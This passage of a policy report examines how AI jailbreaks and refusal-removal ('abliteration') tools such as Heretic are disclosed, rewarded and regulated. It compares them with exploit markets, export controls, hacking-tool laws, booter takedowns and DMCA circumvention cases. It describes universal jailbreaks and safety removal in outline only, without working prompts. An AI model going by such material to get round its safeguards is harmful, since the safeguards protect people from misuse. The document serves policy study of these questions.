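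They also objected to companies deciding for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" over this in their safe harbours, which mostly covered conventional security flaws. A company could therefore withdraw protection from someone whose findings embarrassed it. Even an ideal safe harbour can't exempt a researcher from criminal law. A tester who makes a model produce child abuse images may commit a crime, which is why Britain's new law provides for authorised testing.

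A 2025 follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, shifted the focus from protecting researchers to organising their reports. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover much more than conventional security, and a shared system for sending each report to every company it affects. The shared system is the proposal most relevant to jailbreaks that work on several models. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) had already made the case for protecting researchers to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that Congress encourages protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

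Companies have agreed to only part of this. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise for its customers to adopt. Adopters agree not to sue over good-faith AI testing, to exempt it from some of their terms, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The promise covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on five companies' models would need a promise from each.

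HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the scheme, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's questions about it. By early December 2026, no leading developer appeared to have made both promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

Developers have been more willing to give access to testers they choose. OpenAI commissions work from a network of vetted testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that lets vetted security professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). These schemes give testers access that a safe harbour would not, but the company decides who takes part, and testers who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

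### Bounties and secrecy

Several developers pay for jailbreaks, but mostly for universal ones, which unlock many requests at once.

| Programme | Scope | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier bounty (2025) | Universal jailbreaks of filters not yet in public use | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty (2025) | One prompt that gets answers to ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invitees |
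| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program (from July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for biological questions | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (from March 2026) | Hijacked AI agents, leaked company information and evasion of account controls | Not announced | Anyone who applies |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme (2026) | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | Not announced | Security researchers |

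Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the 2025 bounty, which followed an earlier private one. Testing filters before release is sensible because the company can fix them before customers depend on them or attackers can reach them.

OpenAI's public programme puts jailbreaks out of scope and considers flaws outside its listed categories only if they offer a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps" (OpenAI, 2026). Few jailbreaks can be fixed so neatly. OpenAI also reasonably doesn't want to pay people for making a model swear or repeat what a search engine would find. But someone who finds a moderately useful jailbreak for writing scam emails may have nobody to sell it to except a criminal, and little reason not to post it for free.

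Secrecy terms differ more than the payments do. In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw without notice from the company, but it supports their right to publish eventually and says it only wants to coordinate the timing. This is close to the software norm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. The standing programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in July also requires an agreement. None of the three announcements mentions a date after which participants may publish.

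Few results are public. OpenAI doubled the top reward in July without saying whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. The increase might mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI valued them more. Anthropic has at least reported more than 1,700 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, but outsiders would learn more if they also knew how close the testers came.

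The main complaint about secrecy is that it keeps other developers from learning about a weakness they may share. Longpre and colleagues warn that research stays in silos when people share it only with a few contacts. A non-disclosure agreement can forbid them from sharing it more widely. A participant who suspected that a GPT-5.5 jailbreak also worked on Gemini could not safely send it to Google. An agreement that covers "findings" as well as prompts could even stop the participant from telling the public that a jailbreak exists. Governments and customers can use that information without seeing the prompt, as AISI's six-hour result for GPT-5.5 shows.

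The reply to this complaint is that a universal jailbreak for biological weapons is about the worst thing to publish, that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and that OpenAI could warn other developers itself. The case for keeping the wording of such a jailbreak from the public seems overwhelming, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from Google or Anthropic, whose models might give the same answers. OpenAI could address most of the complaint by letting participants report in confidence to every affected developer. 0DIN already gives extra weight to jailbreaks that affect several companies, so treating them as a shared problem isn't new.

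Secrecy is harder to defend for mild jailbreaks than for severe ones. If weaker models give the same help, publishing the jailbreak adds little risk, and other researchers can learn from the example.

### Publishing the 2024 research on refusal

The paper by Arditi and colleagues showed that people can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals. It is a good test of these choices because developers could not have fixed the models already on people's computers. Warning Meta or Mistral 90 days early would have helped them only with later releases.

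The research had been public since 2024, as the American law firm Akerman points out, but Heretic didn't turn it into a tool that almost anyone could use until late 2025. NPR reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026. The paper made these models possible, but much of the growth came after others had turned the idea into easy-to-use software.

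Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Arditi felt torn about whether sites should host such models, but the remark did not express regret about publishing the paper. Critics have also focused on later stages. Alan Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves and objects mainly to the mass distribution of finished models. Weidmann saw no problem at either stage, saying that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

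Later researchers have kept publishing in this area while acknowledging the danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that similar techniques could be misused to suppress refusals. The paper limits the risk by concentrating on analysis and using existing test questions, and it presents the work as a reason to build stronger safeguards. It also links to its code, which helps other researchers check the results but is an odd choice given that warning, since code is what a less skilled person would need most.

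### Does publication help attackers more?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also cited software security practice to argue against the delay. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them noted that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

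Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too much on the comparison with software flaws. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't stop recognising one another by voice. Detecting the fakes is only a partial answer, because attackers can train their systems to evade detection and a detector for phone calls might require mass surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe also suspect that large technology companies could often discover a defensive insight for themselves, while many attackers could not. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't count the wider benefits of open science, which might still justify publication.

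Their argument about social habits doesn't fit jailbreaks of closed models very well. These jailbreaks exploit weaknesses in a digital product that the developer can change for every user at once. The repair may be partial, but in this respect jailbreaks are closer to software flaws than to voice cloning. Safety removal also exploits a digital weakness, but nobody can deliver a repair to the people who have the model files, and many of them wouldn't want one.

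Another part of their framework better explains the history of the refusal research. They expect publication to give the most help to attackers who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Applying a paper's findings takes some programming skill, but nearly anyone can use a finished tool. They also predicted that when an idea was published without a tool, others would often make it easier to use, as happened with Heretic.

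Attackers already had other ways to remove safety measures. Longpre and colleagues list several papers from 2023 on doing so through further training, so the 2024 paper only made removal cheaper and simpler. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept these earlier methods as an excuse for publishing. They think researchers should disregard the arguments that a paper adds little to what is already public or that another group would soon publish the same finding, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

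Open publication has also produced defences. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) describes how three Carnegie Mellon researchers, Muhamed, Diab and Smith, alter a model so that its refusals are harder to remove. On Llama 3, their defence cut the success rate of a standard attack from 85% to 1.8%. Heretic's success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%. The defence also took far fewer resources to apply than those that require training. Researchers at Waterloo have built TamperBench, a free program that tests open-weight models against a range of attacks in a standard way (University of Waterloo, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*). A developer could use it before release to see how well a model's safeguards hold up.

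Researchers would have found these defences much harder to build without knowing how the attacks worked. But the Carnegie Mellon defence arrived more than two years after the refusal paper and about ten months after Heretic. It can protect only models whose developers apply it before release, and attackers can still make use of an 18% success rate. The defence is also public, so people who make uncensored models will study it. So far, publication has probably helped people who want to remove refusals more than people trying to stop them.

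Security researchers might still have been right to publish. Developers and governments decide which models are safe to release, and they would decide badly if they believed that a determined user could not undo refusal training. That argument supports publishing the finding and tests of how well the method works on different models, but it gives much less support to releasing an automatic tool. Heretic has been useful as a benchmark for defences, but its makers could have served that purpose by sharing it only with researchers, an option that Shevlane and Dafoe suggest for risky tools. Weidmann wanted everyone to have unrestricted models, and limited sharing would not have achieved that goal.

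## A precedent: the trade in software exploits and attack services

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can sell it instead of reporting it. Governments have spent more than a decade trying to control this trade through export licences and criminal law. Police have also repeatedly closed websites that sell attacks to people who can't carry them out themselves. Early versions of the rules threatened ordinary security research, and negotiators, judges and companies later narrowed them. The biggest police operations cut attacks by about a third, but only for six to ten weeks.

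### Who buys exploits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for instance to run an attacker's program on someone else's computer. It is worth most while the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker has not released a fix. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes who buys exploits. It draws on interviews with people in the business and on a private collection of exploits.

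Software companies pay bounties for reports of flaws so they can fix them, and a finder usually only has to prove that an attack is possible. Governments and defence contractors buy exploits for spying, sabotage or testing their own systems. They pay more because they want finished code that works reliably on every version of the target. Criminals also buy exploits, often bundled in a kit. An exploit kit runs on a web page and tries to break into each visitor's browser, so the customer doesn't have to understand the exploits inside. The kits mostly relied on flaws that already had a fix, because many people had not installed it.

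Governments used to buy exploits largely through brokers. By 2017 many developers preferred to deal with customers directly, partly because brokers had resold the same exploit to several buyers. Buyers usually want exclusive use of an exploit. Some lease one for about two years. Others pay a developer to hold one in reserve because their own rules limit how many flaws they may keep for each system.

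The business was also small. Insiders told Ablon and Bogart that about two dozen companies sold to the United States and its allies, and gave estimates ranging from 300 to 3,000 for the number of first-rate researchers worldwide.

### How long an exploit stays secret

RAND's collection covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Analysts searched public sources for signs that someone else had found each flaw. They estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter stayed secret for less than about 18 months, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. Once a developer had found a usable flaw, writing the exploit took a median of 22 days.

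RAND's 5.7% figure, a median across years that varied widely, may understate the yearly risk of a flaw coming to light. If flaws came to light at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% did so each year. That average is partly a projection, because more than half of the flaws were still secret when the study ended. Only 61% of the entries had dates complete enough to use.

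Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out a more basic limit, which is that RAND could measure only public disclosure. Governments that stockpile flaws mainly worry that a rival's spies will find the same ones, and those spies don't announce what they find. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, who runs the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, put the average life of an exploit at about one year, much shorter than RAND's estimate. Exodus shares flaws with its subscribers and announced in 2016 that it would disclose them after 90 days, so one would expect its exploits to have shorter lives. Even in RAND's collection, exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

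An exploit can therefore keep its value for a long time, but only while few people know about it. One report to the software's maker can lead to a patch that destroys most of that value, so sellers limit who gets the exploit. Ablon and Bogart think scarcity accounts for more of the price than labour does.

### How jailbreaks compare

Like exploits, jailbreaks for closed models lose value when the developer learns about them, and AI developers pay bounties for them. But jailbreaks are much less scarce. Hobbyists post working ones for free, while a good exploit takes a skilled specialist weeks to write. Universal jailbreaks of the best-defended models may be scarce enough to sell for prices like those of exploits, but there is no good public evidence of a private market in them. No one seems to have measured how often two people independently find the same jailbreak.

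Patching also works differently for closed AI models. A software patch protects only the people who install it, which is why sellers of exploit kits could make money from old flaws. A fix to a closed model reaches every user at once, leaving no outdated copies on which a jailbreak would still work.

Ablon and Bogart found 13 flaws they call "immortal", which remain in a product forever because its maker no longer updates it. These are a closer parallel to open-weight models, since every downloaded model is in much the same position as such a product.

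Jailbreaks for closed models are also harder to hide in use than exploits. An exploit runs on the victim's computer, where the software's maker may never see it, but a jailbreak passes through the developer's systems each time it is used. Jailbreak services sell access to anyone who pays, even though this exposure should make them even more careful about sharing. They can do so because a replacement is usually easy to find. These services are more like websites that rent out attacks by the month than like sellers in the government exploit market.

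### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to license exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each country writes its own rules to carry it out. In 2013 its members, then 41, added an entry on "intrusion software", which is roughly software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. Licences were required for products that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and for the technology used to develop it, but not for the intrusion software itself. The members wanted to control sales of spyware systems to repressive governments while still letting researchers carry an exploit across a border.

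At least one seller reacted quickly. Just Security reports that VUPEN, a French company that had supplied exploits to the US National Security Agency, announced that it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries. Its founder later started another exploit business, Zerodium, in the United States, where the new entry was not yet law. It is unclear how far the rules influenced that move, but the difference in national laws gave sellers a reason to relocate.

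In May 2015 BIS, the Commerce Department office involved in the 2026 order on Fable 5, published a draft American rule. It drew what Learn Export Compliance calls a "deluge" of comments, many warning that it would discourage legitimate research. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that security companies including Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition of intrusion software also covered protective products, which often work by changing how other programs run. The control on technology was a bigger problem for individual researchers because it covered proof-of-concept exploits, the demonstrations they send to a software maker to show that a flaw is real. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence before explaining a flaw to a company in Germany.

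This objection was stronger than the usual complaint about paperwork, because a licence can take weeks and everyone who uses the faulty software remains exposed while the applicant waits. The rule would also have put the heaviest burden on people who work openly, since criminals don't apply for licences. BIS withdrew the draft, and the United States asked the other members to change the entry.

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5 in 2026, was among the technical experts who helped with those negotiations. A participant wrote in The Hill that the aim was to prevent unintended consequences for internet defences. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to an attack. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) describes these as minor changes in wording,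 but they removed the main threat to researchers. Moussouris told CyberScoop that people doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad.

BIS issued a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It restricts exports to certain countries and governments and exports meant for malicious use, but broadly permits legitimate security work, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The law firm considers the rule complex, and BIS had to publish a long guide, *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). A defence contractor with lawyers can handle that complexity more easily than someone who looks for flaws in their spare time. Nobody appears to have shown that the controls kept exploits from the governments they were aimed at.

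The rule would do little about AI jailbreaks. A prompt is text rather than a product for delivering intrusion software, and most uncensored models on public sites would probably fall under the exception for widely available software. The rule might cover a model specially trained to write stealthy attack code and sold privately abroad. It therefore affects part of the paid trade but almost none of the free sharing.

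### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the same market by agreement rather than licensing. It covers commercial products and services that let customers get into devices or networks remotely without permission. In April 2025 it produced a code for governments on regulating, buying and using these tools responsibly. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), published by the UK government, describes the code as voluntary and non-binding.

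The French Foreign Ministry counted 21 governments supporting the code at the Paris conference where it appeared, and Lawfare later counted 25. Governments are important customers for exploits, so a promise about whom they buy from could influence sellers even without a new law. A seller who wants contracts with several of these countries would have reason to avoid abusive clients. But sellers whose customers are all outside the group can ignore the code without losing business.

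*Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* (Martin, 2025) reports that participants worried about winning over the market. The organisers have since begun consulting on a second code, for companies and researchers, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. An equivalent code for AI would have less leverage, because governments are not known to be big customers of jailbreak services and so couldn't use their spending to discipline sellers like Kriminal's.

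### Laws on hacking tools

Export rules apply when a tool crosses a border, while criminal law can apply to making or selling it within a single country. The main international model is article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. It requires countries to punish people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if they intend it to be used for that. The Register (2009) notes that the treaty excludes tools produced or distributed for legitimate security purposes. Countries may opt out of much of the article, but not the part about selling passwords and access codes.

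The word "primarily" was a compromise between banning tools made only for crime and banning every tool that criminals use. The first ban would have been nearly impossible to enforce, because a seller can invent a harmless use for almost anything, and the second would have covered much of a network administrator's software.

Britain took a different approach in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a provision in force since 2008. It applies to any "article", including a program or data, whatever its maker designed it for. Liability depends on the accused person's state of mind. A person commits an offence by making or supplying an article intending it to be used for computer crime, or by supplying one believing that such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

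The second of these offences worried people who publish security tools, because anyone who releases a popular password tester can predict that some criminals will use it. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales reduces the risk of prosecution. Under it, prosecutors should consider whether the developer made the tool solely for crime, whether it is on sale through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. But the guidance can change without a vote in Parliament and doesn't bind a court.

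Germany added section 202c to its criminal code in August 2007. It punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. The section did not specify whose purpose counted or how to prove it. The head of a security company and a university lecturer, who both used attack tools in their work, were among several people who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

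The court declined to take up the complaints in May 2009, but it explained why the complainants faced little risk of prosecution. According to the central passage, quoted in a presentation from a Chaos Computer Club event, § 202c covers only programs that someone developed or modified with the intention of committing the listed crimes, and that intention must also have shown itself outwardly. A program that is merely suitable for crime is not covered. The headnotes to the decision, Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), also deal with people who obtain or pass on tools for security tests. The court found that the complainants lacked the necessary intent even where they had handled real malicious software. In *Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB*, the lawyer Kerner describes the decision as an instruction to read the law in line with the constitution.

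| Law | Which tools it covers | What the accused must intend or believe |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, article 6 | Programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | That someone will use the tool for such a crime |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including a program or data | That someone will use it for computer crime or, for suppliers, that this is likely |
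| German criminal code, section 202c | Programs that someone developed or modified to commit listed crimes, with outward signs of that aim | That they are preparing such a crime |

The German test gives toolmakers the clearest protection, because they can design a program for honest testing without worrying about who downloads it. It is also the easiest to evade, because a criminal can sell an unmodified testing tool, such as one of the 14 conventional scanners in Trim's platform, and the program still won't meet the definition. The British test could cover that seller, since it depends on what the seller believes about the customers.

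For the same reason, section 3A fits jailbreak services sold on crime forums better than the other two laws do. It is less clear whether the section covers a person who posts a general jailbreak or an uncensored model. A prosecutor would also have to link the jailbreak or model to computer crime in particular. Selling a jailbreak for writing scam emails may be an offence under fraud law, but it isn't obviously one under section 3A.

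### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Websites that host code have had to make similar distinctions without a court's help. In March 2021, attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world through a set of flaws called ProxyLogon. Microsoft blamed hackers working for the Chinese state. The Hacker News (2021) reports that a security researcher uploaded a proof-of-concept exploit to GitHub, which removed it because it targeted a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were using.

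Researchers objected strongly. Because Microsoft owns GitHub, it appeared to be protecting its own product in a way it might not have protected a competitor's. The security company Tenable made a more practical argument in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, that attackers already had working exploits and the removal mainly kept defenders from studying one. This argument is persuasive for the groups that had started the attacks, but less so for unskilled latecomers, who might well have used a ready-made exploit while thousands of servers were still unpatched.

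In April 2021, GitHub asked for comments on new rules. Hanley (2021), in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, distinguished "actively harmful content" from code that people store for research. After a month of debate, GitHub adopted a more permissive version, which it explained in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). When later asked about Heretic, GitHub described this policy, which bans direct support for unlawful attacks. The ban covers only attacks that cause technical harm, such as data loss or downtime, and GitHub assumes that people who post dual-use material mean well.

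As worded in July 2026, the policy has an emergency exception that lets GitHub restrict a particular copy of dual-use code when abuse is very widespread and attackers are using the site itself to deliver the code. GitHub normally does this by requiring visitors to log in, and removes the code only as a last resort. It tries to contact the owner, keeps the restriction temporary where it can, and offers an appeal. GitHub says it isn't trying to remove every copy. The March 2021 removal would have been hard to justify under these rules unless attackers were fetching the exploit directly from GitHub.

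The test of "direct support" for an attack suits exploits better than it would the models on Hugging Face. Malicious code may connect to GitHub during an attack, which leaves evidence. People usually download an uncensored model once and use it elsewhere, so Hugging Face would rarely see evidence linking the model to a crime.

GitHub is also stricter with npm, its library of ready-to-install software packages, which it regards as a place for running code rather than researching it. The same division would make sense for AI. A host could tolerate a model file that researchers want to examine but refuse to run it for visitors.

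### Closing services that sell attacks

The best measurements of what happens after a takedown come from studies of "booters", websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic, usually for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Like AI jailbreak services, booters charge low prices, serve unskilled customers and resell each other's capacity.

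In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared weekly attack numbers before and after police action. Their main data came from decoy machines that recorded a common type of attack. They also collected the running totals that most booters publish to impress customers. Using a statistical model that accounted for the season and the rising trend, they predicted the number of attacks for each week between June 2016 and April 2019. They found five periods when the actual number fell well below the prediction.

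| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter marketplace, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, along with other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
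| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Researchers who look for drops in attacks first and match them to events afterwards can mistake a coincidence for an effect. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove causes, but the pattern across countries supports their interpretation. After the Webstresser operation, for example, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

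The effect of HackForums closing its marketplace is hard to separate from that of an international police operation in December 2016, which fell within the 13 weeks after the closure. Police arrested 34 people and cautioned or interviewed 101. Arrests by themselves seem to have done less. In September 2016 Israeli police arrested two men accused of running vDOS, a major booter, and the model shows no significant drop then. The largest percentage fall followed a court sentence, but other disruptions were going on at the same time, so the researchers doubt that sentences have a consistent effect.

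Broad operations worked better than closing one service, however large. They made it harder for customers to find any working booter. The December 2018 seizures also left a single service with about 60% of the reported market, which gave police an obvious next target. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp and colleagues used data from internet providers to study the same seizures. They also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned at a new address.

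Warning adverts were the cheapest measure, at a few thousand pounds. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google adverts telling young people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about seven months, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The campaign probably worked by correcting a widespread belief among newcomers that using a booter was legal. Attacks on British targets began growing again a few months after it ended. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

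A larger operation produced a similar but shorter fall. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines the December 2022 seizure of 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets, which gave them unusually good data but also a stake in the result. Just over half of the booters came back, typically within a day, but their new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones.

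The total number of attacks still fell by only 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so those figures may overstate the effect of the seizures. The two largest booters survived, and new ones appeared. When police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, all 11 booters behind them returned and the number of attacks barely changed. Their operators had learned to prepare, and some bought a new address and had the site running within an hour.

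Seizures may have slower effects that don't show up in attack counts. Vu and colleagues found that forum members were more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier and less likely to think booters were legal. The NCA had also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, which made customers less sure whom to trust. The agency later asked Google to remove booters from its search results, and almost none appear there now.

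Cutting off payments had a more lasting effect on at least one seller. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Most known AI jailbreak services already take cryptocurrency, so they may never have attracted the less committed customers who won't pay that way.

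If jailbreak services behave like booters, seizing one website, as in Microsoft's case, should have an effect for a few weeks at most. Closing many services at once and removing them from search results would probably achieve more. Advertisements would be cheap to try, but their warnings would have to be narrower than the British ones, because using an uncensored model usually isn't a crime, whereas attacking someone with a booter nearly always is. Customers of jailbreak services can also switch to a downloaded model, an option that booter users lack.

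### The arrest of Blackhole's author

Blackhole was the best-known exploit kit of the early 2010s. Criminals rented it to infect the computers of people who visited a compromised web page. In October 2013 Russian police arrested its developer, known as Paunch, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in prison. The kit needed his frequent updates to stay ahead of antivirus software, so it became useless within weeks of his arrest. An arrest can therefore destroy a criminal product when one person maintains it and nobody else can take over. Uncensored models and free tools such as Heretic don't depend on one person in this way.

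Demand for exploit kits continued, and customers moved to rivals such as Magnitude and Neutrino. By 2015 another kit, Angler, had become the leader. Angler disappeared in mid-2016, after Russian police arrested a gang that had been running it, and other kits took over some of its business.

The whole trade shrank over the following years, probably more because of changes to browsers than because of arrests. Browsers began to update automatically and dropped Flash, a plug-in with many flaws that the kits had exploited. These changes removed the large population of outdated computers the kits depended on.

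## A precedent: copy protection and the ban on circumvention tools

British and German laws on hacking tools depend largely on what someone intended the tool to do. American copyright law has been stricter since 1998, when Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) banned supplying tools that get past digital locks on copyrighted works, even if nobody uses them to infringe copyright. The ban has driven several companies out of the market, but free programs have usually remained available. It probably doesn't apply to AI jailbreaks or safety removal, because a model's refusals don't lock up anything that copyright protects.

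### Breaking a lock and supplying the tool

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* separates the ban on breaking digital locks from two bans on trafficking in tools. Breaking a lock that controls access to a work, such as the encryption on a film, is illegal. Breaking a lock that only prevents copying is legal, though the copying itself may infringe copyright. Making, selling or giving away a tool for breaking either kind of lock is illegal.

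The trafficking ban covers a tool if its makers designed it primarily to get past a lock, if it has little other commercially significant use, or if its supplier markets it for getting past locks. Stoel Rives' *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* likens supplying such a tool to aiding and abetting a break-in. But a supplier can lose a civil case without intending to help anyone infringe. Criminal charges require a wilful violation for profit, so a hobbyist who gives a program away mainly risks lawsuits.

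Most disputes depend on two definitions. Under the statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, to circumvent a lock is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority. A lock "effectively controls access" if reaching the work ordinarily requires applying information, a process or a treatment with the owner's authority. The work must also be under copyright, so the ban doesn't cover a lock on a Shakespeare play.

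Congress wrote some exceptions for researchers into the law. Programmers may get past a lock to make their own software work with somebody else's. Encryption researchers may break the lock on a copy they obtained lawfully, if they first tried to get permission. Security testers need permission from whoever owns or runs the computer, so their exception doesn't cover most unauthorised testing of a chatbot on its developer's machines. The exceptions also cover some tools, but only for the same narrow purposes.

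The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. These exemptions permit only the act of breaking a lock. *Copyright Law of the United States* bars people from using an exemption as a defence to any other claim, such as one over tools. Since 2024, for example, an exemption has let restaurants get past the locks on commercial food equipment to repair it, but a company that sold them a tool for doing so could still be breaking the law.

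### DeCSS

Films on DVD are encrypted, and licensed players hold the keys. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew online figured out how the encryption worked by studying a licensed player's software. They released DeCSS, a small program that decrypted a film so that a computer could store or play it. Johansen said they wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player.

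In January 2000 eight film studios sued three people who had posted DeCSS. Only Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, fought the case to the end. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000) Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for the studios. DeCSS easily met the primary-design test, since all it did was unscramble DVDs. The studios didn't have to prove that anyone had pirated a film with it. Corley couldn't rely on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, because the claim concerned supplying a tool rather than copying. The exception for making software work together didn't help him either, because he had offered the program to the whole world.

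Corley appealed on free-speech grounds and lost in 2001, in *Universal v. Corley*. The appeals court accepted that computer code is speech, because programmers use it to communicate with one another. But code also makes a computer perform tasks, whether or not the person running it understands it. The court held that the government may restrict code because of what it does, as long as the restriction serves a substantial interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

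That reasoning matters for jailbreaks. They are often written in ordinary English, so they look more like speech than DeCSS did, but people can also paste them into a chatbot without understanding why they work. A court that followed *Corley* could therefore uphold a narrow law against distributing ready-made jailbreaks, but it would find it harder to uphold a law that covered a paper explaining the weakness they exploit.

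After the first order against him, Corley had removed DeCSS and linked to other people's copies instead. Kaplan banned the links too, but he worried that ordinary websites would become afraid to link to anything controversial, so he required clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the tool was on the other site, knew it was unlawful, and linked to it to spread it. The appeals court upheld the ban on Corley's links. Under a similar rule for AI, someone who maintained a directory of jailbreaks for people to use would be at risk, while a journalist who linked to one as evidence probably would not.

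The program stayed available anyway. Supporters printed the code on T-shirts, rewrote it as a poem and encoded it in a prime number. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in January 2003, and an appeals court acquitted him again that December. In a separate trade-secret case in California, the group that licenses the encryption won a preliminary injunction in January 2000. An appeals court overturned it for good in 2004 because the group hadn't shown that the information was still secret. Free media players still use software that does much the same thing.

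The copy-protection industry fared even worse in 2007, when someone published a short numerical key for unlocking high-definition discs. AACS, the body that licensed the protection system, sent websites legal demands to remove the key. When the news-sharing site Digg complied, its users reposted the key until the founder, Kevin Rose, gave up deleting it. The little-known key soon appeared on hundreds of thousands of pages. AACS also changed the key for new discs, but hobbyists quickly found the replacement, and the old key still unlocked discs already on sale.

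Most jailbreaks probably wouldn't provoke a revolt like the one at Digg, where users were defending a number they could memorise against an industry many of them disliked, and the legal demands had themselves become news. But a developer that tries to remove every mention of a jailbreak before fixing it takes a similar risk.

### youtube-dl

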